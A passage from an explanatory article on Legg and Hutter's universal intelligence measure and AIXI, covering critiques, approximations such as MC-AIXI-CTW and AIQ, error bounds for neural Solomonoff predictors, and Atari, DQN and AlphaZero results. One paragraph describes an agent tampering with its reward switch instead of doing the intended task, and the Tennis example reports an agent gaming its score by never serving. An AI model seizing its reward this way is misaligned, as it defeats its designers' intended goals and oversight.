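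Another reply is to start from what people already know. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* proposes placing prior knowledge, in the extreme case all of science, before the data that a predictor has to continue. The choice of machine can change predictions arbitrarily only when the data are short, and adding this knowledge ensures that they never are. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) proposes that people agree on a machine that physics makes accessible and that has short interpreters for the particular machines used in the paper's proofs, so that the exact choice matters little for the results. *Ultimate Intelligence Part I* (2015) goes further and takes the universe as the reference machine, so that the complexity of a message is the volume of the smallest physical machine that can compute it.

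The argument from prior knowledge is sound for prediction but only partly carries over to agents. If a record of the world shows someone departing from the policy without punishment, it refutes a dogmatic prior, but not the hypothesis that the punishment applies to this agent alone. Anyone with ordinary background knowledge would find that hypothesis absurd, but that judgement has to come from the prior.

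In practice, the replies probably rule out the worst machines, but they also change what Υ measures. A score based on our physics and our science measures the ability to succeed in worlds that resemble ours. Most people probably mean something like that by general intelligence, but it is narrower than the word "universal" suggests.

### No free lunch

The "no free lunch" theorems concern averages over all possible problems, and a small example shows why they hold. A predictor has seen the ten bits 0101010101 and has to guess the eleventh. Of the 2,048 strings of eleven bits, two begin this way, one ending in 0 and the other in 1. The same is true of every other ten-bit beginning. Averaged evenly over all the strings, a predictor that follows the pattern is right half the time, and so is one that guesses at random or one that always predicts the opposite of the pattern.

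Bruce Edmonds argued from these theorems that universal intelligence is impossible. The theorems do not apply directly, because Υ gives environments unequal weights, as any measure over infinitely many of them must.

That does not explain why simple environments should get the larger weights. Legg and Hutter justify that choice by Occam's razor, which favours 0 as the next bit in the example above. An agent that follows the razor gains an advantage only if simple patterns continue more often than they do in the even average, which is an assumption about the world. The great success of short equations in physics is good evidence that the assumption holds in our world, but it is no evidence about worlds in general. A defender of Υ who relies on it is again measuring intelligence for worlds like ours.

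Leike and Hutter showed that any computable agent scores close to the maximum on some reference machine, and that AIXI scores close to the minimum on others. This revives much of the original objection in another form, because the formula gives no reason to prefer one agent over another unless there is a reason to prefer some reference machines.

Legg and Hutter also say that a more general theorem of this kind might limit the Υ of every agent that a computer can run, though they knew of no such theorem. The limit could not apply to AIXI, which is uncomputable. They write that if people scored above the limit, it would show that human thought has an uncomputable element.

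### An agent inside its own world

AIXI affects its environment only through its actions, and the environment affects AIXI only through observations and rewards. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but does not think that the game is simulating them. A real machine is part of the world it acts on, so a fire or a power cut can stop its processor. AIXI cannot represent this possibility, because nothing that happens in any environment it considers can change its policy.

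Other agents cause a related problem when they are as powerful as the agent trying to predict them. AIXI considers only environments that a program can generate, and no program can generate AIXI's own behaviour. Its hypotheses therefore leave out any world that contains a second AIXI, and the theorem that its predictions approach the truth does not apply there. A computable environment can still include a chess program or any other learner that a computer can run, so Weinbaum and Veitas (2015) go too far when they object, in *Open Ended Intelligence*, that Legg and Hutter's definition leaves out all environments with other intelligent agents.

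Simply adding the missing agents to the list of hypotheses does not work. Suppose two agents each keep a list of policies that the other might follow. The first agent's best policy, given its list, may be absent from the second agent's list. If the second agent adds it, its own best policy may change to one that the first agent has not listed, and this cycle can continue without end. Each agent's list must already contain the policy that the other will choose using its own list. The general requirement that an agent's hypotheses include the truth is called the grain-of-truth condition.

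Wyeth and Hutter studied the most direct repair, an agent they call joint AIXI, which treats its own actions as part of the sequence it predicts. One of their test environments returns each action, 0 or 1, as the reward. They prove that for some sequences of actions, the predictor never converges on this rule, though a person would see it at once. No program can generate those sequences, and joint AIXI might never choose one, so the proof rules out a guarantee of learning but doesn't show that the agent would fail in practice. They also prove that if the predictor rescales its probabilities to add up to 1, it eventually learns any deterministic environment.

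Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, also have the agent predict its own actions, and they solve the problem of the lists. Each hypothesis is a whole universe, which generates the agent's actions as well as its observations and rewards, so the agent learns about itself the way it learns about everything else, by observation. Their predictor covers universes whose inhabitants use the same predictor. Its definition avoids the endless regress of "I predict that you predict that I predict" by requiring a fixed point, a set of predictions that remains correct when every agent takes it into account. Meulemans and colleagues prove that such a predictor exists. If the true universe is among the hypotheses, the agents' predictions about themselves and one another approach the truth.

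Self-prediction can change what an agent does. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose both get 3 points if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Defecting scores higher whatever the other player does, so an agent that treats the other's choice as independent of its own will defect. But suppose the other player is probably a copy of the agent, and the agent thinks there is a 90% chance that both will choose alike. It then expects 2.7 points if it cooperates and 1.4 if it defects, so it cooperates. The preference for short programs encourages such reasoning, because a program for a universe with two copies of an agent needs to describe that agent only once.

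Philosophers disagree about whether this is rational. Causal decision theory judges an action only by what it causes, so it still recommends defecting, because the agent's choice does not cause the copy's choice. Meulemans and colleagues adopt the rival theory, evidential decision theory, under which an agent also counts what its action reveals about the world. They argue that this theory suits an agent that is part of the world it models, and that it matches how current AI models predict text and actions together.

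The new framework makes dogmatic beliefs worse. An ordinary AIXI can wrongly expect lower rewards if it departs from its policy. A self-predicting agent can also take the departure itself as evidence that it lives in a universe with low rewards, so it will avoid departing. The framework also leaves out agents that rewrite their own policy or whose surroundings rewrite it, so it does not cover the power cut. No physical machine can carry out the framework's exact calculations over infinitely many universes.

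### Computing cost

People usually count speed as part of intelligence, but the formula allows an agent unlimited time to choose each action. Several of the definitions that Legg and Hutter collected mention limited resources. Ray Kurzweil's, for example, refers to using "optimally limited resources" to achieve goals. Legg and Hutter call such additions "either superfluous, or wrong". They argue that if limits are an unavoidable part of reality, the definition need not mention them, and that if someone discovered a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. They also point out that nobody would call a rat with human abilities more intelligent than a human just because the rat's brain is smaller.

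The rat example shows that efficiency differs from intelligence. The claim that limits are superfluous is weaker, because the formula's environment always stays the same until the agent acts. In traffic or conversation, the situation changes while the agent is deciding, so an agent that takes a century over each decision achieves nothing. One could write environments that change while the agent calculates, but in Legg and Hutter's framework the calculations take no time.

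The philosopher Ned Block raised a related objection with an imaginary machine that passes for intelligent by looking up every answer in an enormous table. Legg and Hutter reply that they do not care how an agent works if it succeeds in a wide range of environments. They give the same reply to John Searle's Chinese room argument that a system could behave intelligently without understanding anything. Understanding matters to them only if it affects performance, which Υ already measures.

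Leike and Hutter's mathematics gives a more precise version of Block's machine. In their version of the measure, which discounts later rewards, a table of AIXI's first moves can score arbitrarily close to AIXI. With a discount factor of 0.95 per step, a table covering 100 steps would come within 0.006 of AIXI's score. If the environment could return four different responses at each step, the table would need about 5 × 10⁵⁹ entries. Such a table could not physically be built and would learn nothing, yet it would outrank any person or computer with a lower Υ score. Under François Chollet's rival definition, which measures how efficiently a system turns knowledge and experience into new skills, it would score very low. Legg and Hutter value efficiency as a goal for AI research and note that Υ favours agents that learn from little data, but the formula does not distinguish a fast learner from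 a table that already holds the answers.

### Goals as external rewards

In the formula, every goal reaches the agent as a reward from the environment. Weinbaum and Veitas object that general intelligence begins earlier, when an agent works out which problems are worth solving. They argue that a single goal that included all others would not help, because any action that served some goals would damage others.

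Υ can account for part of this. If an environment rewards scientific discoveries, an agent has to choose its own research problems and will score higher if it chooses well. Legg and Hutter treat creativity as something that matters through its effect on performance. But the environment still determines that discoveries are worth making, whereas people sometimes change what they want from life. Weinbaum and Veitas offer no measure of this ability. Their alternative treats intelligence as a process in which agents and their goals take shape together, and they describe it as a concept "that can never be spoken of clearly".

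Legg and Hutter point out that an agent that controlled its own rewards could give itself the maximum all the time, which they compare to a person taking drugs. Placing the rewards in the environment rather than inside the agent solves this in the formal definition, but a physical agent shares its world with the sensor or computer that issues its rewards and may be able to tamper with it. If an environment contains a switch that sets the reward to its maximum, an agent that presses the switch has a high value by definition, whether or not it has done the task the designer intended.

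## Can the formula be turned into a working agent or a usable test?

No program can compute AIXI or Υ exactly, but programs can approximate both. An approximation of AIXI has to consider fewer environments and use less computation to look ahead. An approximation of Υ has to test an agent on a sample of environments, since no test can include infinitely many.

### AIXI with limits on time and length

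AIXItl, Hutter's computable version of AIXI, considers only programs shorter than *l* bits and gives each one *t* steps of computing time per round. In every round it runs all of them and follows the one with the highest provable value. Each additional bit of program length doubles the work. About 10³⁰ programs are shorter than 100 bits, roughly the length of a dozen characters of text. A computer that ran a billion programs per second would need 40 trillion years to choose one action.

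### How MC-AIXI-CTW predicts

*A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2009) describes MC-AIXI-CTW, the first agent to approximate AIXI directly and run on an ordinary computer. Like AIXI, it separates prediction from planning, but it predicts with context-tree weighting (CTW) instead of a mixture of all programs and plans with Monte Carlo tree search (MC) instead of an exhaustive look-ahead.

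The agent records its actions, observations and rewards as one long string of bits. Its hypotheses are small decision trees that predict the next bit from the most recent ones. For example, a tree might use one probability for the next bit if the last bit was 1. If the last bit was 0, the tree also checks the bit before that and uses one of two other probabilities. The tree estimates each probability by counting the bits that followed the same context earlier in the string. If a context has been followed by *a* zeros and *b* ones, the estimated probability that the next bit is 1 is (*b* + ½) / (*a* + *b* + 1). After three ones and one zero, the estimate is 0.7.

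Nobody knows in advance which tree suits an environment, so the agent averages over all trees up to a chosen depth and gives smaller trees more weight. Each tree's starting weight is 2^(−length), as in Solomonoff induction, but here the length is the number of bits in a short code for the tree's shape. The tree just described takes five bits if the maximum depth is three, so its starting weight is 1/32.

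More than 10¹⁸⁰ trees look back ten bits or fewer, too many to average one by one. Context-tree weighting calculates the exact average in a number of steps proportional to the depth. It stores one large tree and works up from the ends of the branches. At each branching point, it gives half the weight to the hypothesis that older bits don't matter and half to the hypothesis that they do. For the second hypothesis, it multiplies the results from the two branches below.

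The string 010101010 shows how this works when the agent can look back only one bit. The first bit serves as context for the other eight. A tree that ignores context uses only the counts, four ones and four zeros, and gives those eight bits a probability of about 0.001. A tree that uses the previous bit gives them a probability of about 0.075, because every 1 follows a 0 and every 0 follows a 1. The two trees started with equal weights, but the second now has 70 times the weight of the first. Their weighted prediction is that the next bit is 1 with a probability of 0.89.

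An agent does not need to predict its own actions, so MC-AIXI-CTW uses action bits as context without learning to predict them. It also keeps a separate tree for each bit of the observation and reward, which helps when different parts of an observation follow different rules.

### How MC-AIXI-CTW plans

AIXI evaluates every possible future up to its horizon. In one test game, the agent has four actions and 65,536 possible observations at each move, so four moves allow more than 10²¹ futures, even without counting different rewards. MC-AIXI-CTW instead samples a few hundred or a few thousand of these futures.

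Each sample starts from the agent's current situation. The agent picks a simulated action, and the predictor draws an observation and reward from its own probabilities. This repeats along branches the agent has already explored until it reaches a new one. The agent adds that branch to its search tree, then acts at random up to the horizon and totals the simulated rewards. It then updates the average reward of every action along the path. The predictor learns from the simulated bits as if they were real, so the agent has to undo that learning before the next sample.

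To decide which branch to explore, the agent adds a bonus to each action's average that is larger for actions it has tried less often. Suppose that after 100 samples, one action has an average of 0.6 from 90 tries and another has 0.4 from 10 tries. With a standard form of the bonus, the scores are about 0.83 and 1.08, so the agent tries the second action next. Programs for the board game Go already used this rule. As the number of samples grows without limit, the result approaches that of the exhaustive calculation.

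Veness and colleagues proved that the predictor, if its trees are deep enough, learns any environment whose next observation depends in an unchanging way on a fixed number of recent rounds. They also argued that the whole agent approaches the best possible average reward in such environments if no mistake is permanent, but they said this argument wasn't completely rigorous.

### Eight small problems and Pacman

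Veness and colleagues tested the agent on eight small problems. They give the following resources for near-optimal play, along with the agent's average reward per round.

| Problem | Rounds of experience | Search time per action | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor of four cells | 5,000 | 0.1 s | 0.50 |
| Cheese maze | 2,500 | 0.5 s | 1.28 |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 10.6 s | 1.12 |
| Extended tiger | 50,000 | 12.6 s | 3.97 |
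| 4 × 4 grid | 25,000 | 0.3 s | 0.24 |
| Noughts and crosses | 500,000 | 4.1 s | 0.60 |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 10,000 | 2.5 s | 0.25 |
| Kuhn poker | 5,000,000 | 0.1 s | 0.06 |

The problems are small, but several are not trivial. In the tiger problem, one of two doors hides a tiger and the other hides gold. The agent loses 100 points if it opens the tiger's door and gains 10 if it opens the other. It can also listen, which loses it 1 point and gives the right answer 85% of the time. After listening once, the agent would lose 6.5 points on average by opening the door that seems safe. If it listens twice and hears the same answer both times, it would gain about 6.7 points on average by opening that door. The agent has to learn all this from the rewards.

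In the rock-paper-scissors problem, the opponent always repeats rock after winning with it and otherwise plays at random. The best policy is to keep playing scissors, which breaks even on average, until the opponent wins with rock, and then to play paper. This policy averages 0.25 per round, and the agent matched it. In Kuhn poker, a three-card game, the agent faced a perfect opponent, against which the highest possible average is 1/18, or about 0.056. The agent reached that limit to within rounding.

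To see how much the tree search contributed, Veness and colleagues replaced it with a simpler planner that compared only the first actions and then acted at random. The score in the extended tiger problem fell from 3.97 to −0.97. In that problem, the agent can hear the tiger only while sitting and can open a door only while standing, so it must take several steps in the right order. The simpler planner did about as well on most of the other problems, which suggests that those problems tested prediction more than planning.

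One learning method handled all eight problems without being told the rules of any of them, and on each it matched or beat two earlier general-purpose agents. A chess program like Deep Blue doesn't have this range. But the researchers chose the length of the context, the planning horizon and the amount of random exploration separately for each problem, so the agent had some human help. It also learned slowly. In noughts and crosses, it played half a million moves, on the order of 100,000 games, against an opponent that moved at random.

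The largest test was a version of the arcade game Pacman with about 10⁶⁰ possible states. The agent received only 16 bits per move, encoding adjacent walls, any ghosts or food in its direct line of sight, the smell of nearby food, and whether a power pill was active. It learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts, and it improved with more experience and more search. It did not learn to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill, and it sometimes behaved erratically in long, empty corridors.

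### What stopped it from scaling

The agent based its predictions on only the last 96 bits of its history. Each Pacman move takes 26 bits to record (2 for the action, 16 for the observation and 8 for the reward), so 96 bits covers less than four moves, and the agent could not remember which part of the maze it had already cleared. The problem would be much worse with a camera, because even a black-and-white picture of 100 by 100 pixels takes 10,000 bits. The agent would have to look back 10,000 bits to see what the same pixel showed one frame earlier. Looking back further also requires a deeper tree, which has many more contexts, and the agent needs to encounter each one several times before its counts are useful. Veness and colleagues write that it would be unrealistic to expect their agent to cope with real images or sound.

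The Pacman agent was also limited because it planned only four moves ahead. AIXI explores because it can plan over its whole life, but this agent rarely had a reason to. The researchers therefore made it act at random almost all the time at first, and still about 37% of the time after 100,000 moves. This was enough for their test problems, but they expected harder ones to need a better way to explore.

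The hope was that richer predictors could replace the small trees, since the planner works with any predictor that gives probabilities. The agent shows that AIXI's equation can guide the design of a real program. It does not show that the approximation keeps the equation's generality, because almost all computable environments are outside the small class the trees can learn.

### A test made of random programs

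Legg and Veness turned Υ into a test, the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. Calculating the complexity of each environment would be far too slow. An earlier test by Hernández-Orallo and Minaya-Collado required more than two trillion program runs to find the complexity of one 15-symbol program. AIQ avoids this calculation by generating programs at random, symbol by symbol, until an end symbol comes up. Long programs are less likely to occur, so the sample already favours short ones, and AIQ is the agent's average reward over the sample.

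The programs are in BF, a language with eight commands, to which Legg and Veness added one that produces a random symbol. In each round, the test gives the program the agent's latest actions as input. The program's first output symbol becomes the reward, on a scale from −100 to 100, and the next becomes the observation. The test discards any program that takes more than 1,000 steps in a round. It runs every remaining program twice, the second time with the signs of the rewards reversed, so that an agent acting at random scores 0.

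AIQ counts every program that produces an environment, while Υ counts only the shortest. AIQ also stops each trial after a fixed number of rounds and weights all rewards equally, whereas Υ limits the total reward in each environment. These changes make the test practical, but trial length becomes another choice that can affect the ranking.

Legg and Veness compared six agents. In trials of 100,000 rounds they finished in this order, from lowest to highest:

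1. Random chooses every action at random.
2. Freq usually takes the action with the highest average reward so far and ignores its observations.
3. Q(0), a basic form of Q-learning, keeps a table of the long-run value of each action after each observation.
4. Q(λ) also gives credit to earlier actions that led to a reward.
5. HLQ(λ) does the same but adjusts its own learning rate.
6. MC-AIXI is the agent that Veness and colleagues built.

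The two researchers expected this order. In shorter trials, all the learning agents scored lower and MC-AIXI lost its lead, while the others kept their order. MC-AIXI's complex predictor takes longer to learn but eventually does better. AIQ therefore combines final performance with speed of learning, and trial length determines how much each counts.

More planning consistently raised MC-AIXI's score. A longer memory seemed to stop helping at about eight bits, although the measurements were too imprecise to be sure. Many of the sampled environments were very simple. Nearly 40% of the usable programs had ten symbols or fewer, and Legg and Veness found those with fewer than five uninteresting. By about 30 symbols, they could not understand many of the environments. The test spans a wide range of difficulty, but few of its environments resemble anything that people need intelligence for.

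### The anytime test and its human subjects

In 2010 José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe proposed a related test for any subject, including machines, animals and extraterrestrials. They called it an anytime test because the examiner can stop it at any moment and still get a score, which becomes more accurate the longer the test runs. It starts with simple environments and moves to more complex ones as the subject succeeds, so weak and strong subjects, or slow and fast ones, can take the same test. They balanced the rewards so that random behaviour scores zero.

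Insa-Cabrera, Dowe, Hernández-Orallo and others built a simplified prototype and used it in 2011 to compare people with Q-learning. Each environment had three, six or nine locations with random connections between them. A reward and a punishment moved around these locations along a fixed, randomly generated path. The researchers measured each environment's complexity by compressing its description with the file compressor gzip. Legg and Veness report that people did no better than Q-learning.

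The test put a simple Q-learning program level with people, even though the program cannot hold a conversation or learn a trade, so the test misses much of what people mean by general intelligence. The experimenters took the result as a reason to question the choice of environments, among other things. Legg and Veness suspect that the environments had a simple random structure, which suits algorithms better than people. They also object that the prototype did not draw its environments from a universal programming language.

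That objection may not be enough to defend the formula. AIQ uses a universal language, but its environments are also abstract patterns of symbols, and Legg and Veness did not test people on them. Legg and Hutter had themselves suggested that some algorithms might score not far below people on Υ. Weighting environments by simplicity removes the human bias of ordinary intelligence tests, along with most of the situations in which human knowledge and senses are useful.

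### Networks trained on random programs

Neural networks can be far richer predictors than small trees. A neural network is a program with many adjustable numbers, and training changes those numbers to improve its outputs. In *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues trained networks on the outputs of random programs, so that a network might learn to imitate Solomonoff induction without searching through programs.

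The method trains a network to predict the output of random programs. A computer runs each program for a limited time and records the symbols it prints, and the network predicts each symbol from the ones before it. The penalty for each prediction is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability the network gave to the correct symbol, which is 1 bit for a probability of ½ and about 3.3 bits for 0.1.

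To get the lowest average penalty, the network has to match the frequencies in its training data. If 90% of the outputs that begin 2, 4, 6, 8 continue with 10, the best prediction is a 90% chance of 10. Each program is drawn at random with probability 2^(−length), the same weight it has in Solomonoff's mixture, so the best possible network would make Solomonoff's predictions.

Grau-Moya and colleagues prove that the frequencies in the data approach Solomonoff's probabilities as the number of samples grows and the limits on the programs are relaxed. The proof that a network will learn these probabilities also assumes that the network can represent them and that training finds the right settings. The researchers call these assumptions unrealistic.

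They also prove that the random programs need not come from fair coin tosses. In their experiments, a different distribution yielded 137 times as many interesting programs. The predictions remain universal because changing the distribution is equivalent to choosing another reference machine. But the choice of machine can greatly affect predictions before much data has arrived, so deciding which programs are interesting also determines what the network will treat as simple.

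The experiments support the theory where researchers can check it. One used data from random trees like those in MC-AIXI-CTW, for which context-tree weighting gives the best possible predictions. The largest Transformers, the design behind current language models, matched its performance, as did the largest LSTMs, an older design that keeps a running memory. The LSTMs also predicted well on sequences four times as long as those in training. Large Transformers trained on the outputs of universal programs did well on other prediction tasks too, which suggests that they had learned reusable patterns. It is harder to tell how close they came to Solomonoff's predictions, because nobody can compute those exactly.

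### Language models as Solomonoff predictors

Language models are networks trained in the same way, except that their data is mostly text written by people. *Transformers As Approximations of Solomonoff Induction* (2024) and other papers suggest that they also approximate Solomonoff's method. If so, the theory would help explain why learning to predict text leads to such varied abilities.

Wan and Mei (2025) describe their argument in *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* as a proof. A language model can compress a text that it predicts well, because the text then needs few extra bits to specify. The model and the compressed text together form a program that prints the original. Wan and Mei add up the weights of all such programs, one for each random seed that the model could use to continue the text. The total can't exceed the text's Solomonoff probability,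 which includes the weight of every program that prints the text, so this part of the argument is a theorem.

A lower limit alone does not show that the total is close to the Solomonoff probability. A file compressor such as zip gives a lower limit in the same way, and few people would say that zip performs Solomonoff induction. Better training raises the limit, but Wan and Mei give no bound on the gap that remains. To get predictions, they divide the total for a longer text by the total for a shorter one. Both totals can be far too low by different factors, in which case their ratio is an unreliable estimate of the true prediction.

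The result also depends heavily on the choice of reference machine. A model with a billion 16-bit parameters takes 16 billion bits to store, so any program containing it would have a vanishingly small weight. Wan and Mei avoid this by building the trained model into the reference machine, which makes whatever the model predicts well simple by definition.

Wan and Mei also use the theory to explain why larger models do better and why examples in a prompt help. These explanations are analogies, since any predictor that improves with size and data would behave the same way. They tested one practical idea, choosing the prompt examples that the model was least confident about, and it improved results in classifying spam, emotions and news, especially for smaller models. The result supports this method of choosing examples, but it is weak evidence that the model weighs programs by their length.

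*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) makes the general objection that predictive success is "compatible with, but not diagnostic of" Solomonoff-like induction. According to the training theorem, an ideal network weights each source of data by how often it occurs in training. That frequency depends on program length in the experiments with random programs, but this link is missing in human writing, where frequency depends on what people have chosen to write about.

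### When a good average hides large errors

Even a network trained on the right data will only approximate the ideal predictor. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, calculated how much of Solomonoff's guarantee still holds for such a network. They write η for the network's excess loss, which is how many more bits per sequence it loses, on average, than the ideal predictor.

The network's total squared prediction error, averaged over environments in proportion to their weights, exceeds the ideal predictor's by a small amount, at most about 0.7η. In a single environment of complexity K, however, the excess can be of order η · 2^K. Li and Teng prove that this happens for infinitely many environments, so no better general guarantee is possible.

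Their proof puts the error in sequences that rarely occur in training. Suppose an environment has a complexity of about 20 bits, and all its sequences start with an opening that occurs in only one training sequence in a million. A network could give even odds to each of the next 10,000 bits after this opening and be perfect everywhere else. Its average loss would rise by at most 0.01 bits per sequence, too little to notice in the overall results. In this environment, however, the network's total squared error would be at least 5,000, while the ideal predictor's would be at most about 14.

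The theorem shows that a network can have a low average loss and still have such gaps. It doesn't show that real networks have them, and a network that has learned a general rule may apply it correctly even in rare cases. But neither a low training loss nor a high average score over many tasks can rule out these gaps.

Li and Teng also show how to reduce the risk for tasks that matter. If a family of tasks makes up a fraction λ of the training data, the part of the limit that comes from imperfect training is of order η/λ. Raising a family's share from one in a million to one in a hundred therefore reduces that part by a factor of 10,000. This requires knowing in advance which tasks will matter, which is difficult when the system is supposed to handle any task.

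A change of reference machine has a similar effect. If a network trains on one machine's programs and is used in environments weighted by another's, the average error stays finite. But if program lengths on the two machines differ by up to *c* bits, the limit can include a term of order 4^*c* · η. For a ten-bit difference, 4^*c* is about a million.

### When an agent acts on its predictions

An agent's actions partly determine which predictions it needs. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (Suwandi, 2026) extended the analysis to agents that learn a model of the environment while following one policy and then use that model under another.

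The extra risk depends on how much more often the agent reaches a situation under its new policy than it did in training. If it took an action in one training episode in a hundred and now takes it every time, this ratio, written κ, is 100. Suwandi proves that the excess prediction error can be of order κ · η · 2^K. In the example above, the network's errors could occur only when the rare opening and the rare action appear together, so the same 0.01 bits of average loss would allow about a million blind guesses instead of 10,000.

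The errors from the two kinds of rarity multiply when the agent's observations have already revealed which environment it is in and the agent then needs predictions about actions it seldom tried. Until the observations distinguish the rare environment from the common ones, the network makes the same prediction in all of them, so its training on the common ones covers the rare one too.

Bad predictions can also lead to bad decisions. In one of Suwandi's examples, a safe action gives an average reward of 0.5 and an untried action gives 0.9, but the model predicts only 0.1 for the untried one. If the agent took only the safe action during training, its model has no error on the training data. The agent will keep choosing the safe action and get 0.4 less reward on average each time. AIXI has the same problem with a door it wrongly believes to be a trap.

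The opposite error is harder to notice, and a planner will act on it. Suppose an agent makes 20 choices in a row, each either 0 or 1. The average reward is 0.5 for every sequence except 20 zeros, for which it is 0.25. The agent's model predicts 0.75 for 20 zeros and is correct about every other sequence. An agent that chose at random in training would try 20 zeros about once in a million episodes, so the error adds less than a millionth of a bit to the average loss. But a planner that compares all the sequences will choose 20 zeros every time, because the model gives that sequence the highest predicted reward.

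Suwandi also proves a limit on such losses that remains useful when an agent may enter a few situations it never saw in training. Suppose total reward lies between 0 and 1, the excess loss is 0.0001 bits, and in 99% of episodes the agent meets only situations that are at most 100 times as common as in training. The model's estimate of the policy's value is then wrong by at most about 0.07. The remaining 1% of episodes account for 0.01 of this, and ordinary prediction error accounts for the rest. The limit guarantees a good choice between policies only if it holds for both the policy the agent picks and the best one available. Random exploration like MC-AIXI-CTW's can cover the short action sequences in a small game, but the number of sequences doubles with each additional choice between two actions.

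## How did programs learn to beat people at games, and how general were they?

MC-AIXI-CTW learned several small games from rewards alone, but it could not have handled the picture on a television screen. Within a few years there were programs that could, and the best known learned by playing games. Games suit learning agents for practical reasons. Their rules are exact, so every laboratory can run the same environment. The score serves as the reward, so nobody has to decide what counts as success. A computer can also easily play a game millions of times, and a bad move does no damage.

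### Atari games as a stand-in for many environments

Legg and Hutter's formula covers infinitely many environments, most of which would mean nothing to a person. In *The Arcade Learning Environment*, Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2012) proposed a practical substitute, the games of the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977. One of them, Joel Veness, also helped build MC-AIXI-CTW. In their software, each observation is a screen of 160 by 210 pixels in 128 colours. The agent has 18 actions, the nine joystick positions with or without the button, and its reward is the change in the score. The software can run 100 times faster than the console.

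Bellemare and colleagues wanted environments varied enough to support a claim of generality and interesting enough to resemble situations that matter in practice. They also wanted environments designed by someone else, because researchers who write their own test problems may favour their own methods. The Atari games meet these requirements better than random programs do, but they all share a screen and a joystick, and their designers wrote them to entertain people. Success across them shows breadth within one family of environments and is much weaker evidence about computable environments in general.

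The researchers adjusted their first learning agents on five games and then tested them on 50 others. In 40 of the 55 games, learning did better than simple baselines such as pressing the same button throughout. In Tennis, the best policy was never to serve, which avoided losing any points. One method, designed to pick out objects on the screen, worked reasonably well on the five practice games but much worse on the rest, a kind of failure that separate test games can expose.

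Agents that could save a game and try out possible futures did far better than learning agents. In the game Asterix, a tree search scored 290,700, against 987 for the best learning agent. But the search took about 15 seconds to choose each action and needed a perfect copy of the game.

Laboratories were testing agents in so many different ways that Machado, Bellemare and colleagues reviewed the methods and their weaknesses in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017). One weakness is that the emulated console has no randomness, so an agent can succeed by memorising a sequence of button presses. A common remedy is to make the console randomly repeat the previous action a quarter of the time, instead of the one the agent chooses.

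### DQN learns values from pixels

According to *From Atari to EVE Online* (Moufarek and Bolton, 2026), a history of game research at Google DeepMind, the Deep Q-Network (DQN) learned to play 49 Atari games from the screen without game-specific engineering. Simple Q-learning stores its values in a table, but an Atari agent almost never sees exactly the same screen twice, so most of the table would stay empty. DQN replaces the table with a neural network that takes in the last few screens and estimates the long-run value of each action. What the network learns from one screen carries over to similar ones.

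The network learns by comparing each estimate with a new one that takes into account what happened after the action. Suppose it estimates that moving left is worth 5. The agent moves left and gains 1 point, and the network's highest estimate for any action from the next screen is 6. With a discount factor of 0.99, the new target is 1 + 0.99 × 6, or 6.94, so training raises the first estimate from 5 towards 6.94. Nobody tells the agent which action was right. When an action earns points, the estimates for the actions that led to it rise over many such corrections.

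Training on screens in the order they arrive works badly, because consecutive screens are nearly identical and the network loses what it learned in other parts of the game. DQN therefore stores its recent experience and trains on random samples from it, a technique called experience replay. It also calculates its training targets with an older copy of the network, which it updates only occasionally, so that each correction to the network doesn't immediately change the targets.

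In *Nature* in 2015, Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues reported that DQN achieved at least 75% of a professional tester's score in 29 of the 49 games. It scored nothing in Montezuma's Revenge, where the player has to climb down ladders, avoid a skull and fetch a key before earning any points. Like MC-AIXI-CTW, DQN explored by acting at random, which almost never leads to the key. By 2020, later programs had passed the human reference scores in all the standard Atari games.

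### AlphaGo and AlphaZero

Go has about 10¹⁷² possible positions. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, nobody had found a successful set of hand-written rules for judging them. DeepMind's AlphaGo learned to judge them instead, at first from records of human games. It chose moves using tree search and two neural networks. The policy network suggested promising moves, so the search had fewer to consider, and the value network estimated who would win, so the search didn't have to look as far ahead. In 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, about ten years earlier than many experts had expected.

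AlphaGo Zero learned without any human games. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) then extended its method to chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess in which players can return captured pieces to the board as their own. Their program, AlphaZero, starts with the rules and a network with random settings. The network gives both a probability **p** for each move and an expected result *v*, between −1 for a loss and +1 for a win.

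Before each move, AlphaZero simulates hundreds of continuations with a tree search like MC-AIXI-CTW's, but guided by the network. The search favors moves to which the network assigns a high probability, and the network evaluates each new position, so the search doesn't have to play on at random from there. AlphaZero converts the number of times the search tried each move into a new set of probabilities, **π**. These are usually better than the network's own because they take into account the positions that the moves lead to.

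AlphaZero then trains the network to imitate the search. Suppose the network gives a move a probability of 10%, but the continuations look so good that 400 of 800 simulations try it. The search probability is 50%, so training raises the network's figure towards 50%. The network also learns from *z*, the result of the finished game. The whole training rule is to reduce

(z − v)² − Σ πₐ · log pₐ + c · ‖θ‖²

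where the sum runs over the possible moves *a*, and the last term keeps the network's settings θ from growing too large. If the network expected a result of 0.2 and the player won, the first term is 0.8², or 0.64. A better network makes the next search better, and that search provides better probabilities for the network to imitate. Because AlphaZero plays against itself, its opponent is always about as strong as it is.

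Silver and colleagues used 5,000 of Google's specialised chips to play the games and 64 newer ones to train the network. Training took 700,000 steps of 4,096 positions each, or nearly three billion positions. AlphaZero overtook the chess program Stockfish after four hours and the shogi program Elmo after less than two. The trained programs then played matches of 100 games:

| Game | Opponent | Wins | Draws | Losses |
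|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish | 28 | 72 | 0 |
| Shogi | Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero, after 3 days of training | 60 | none | 40 |

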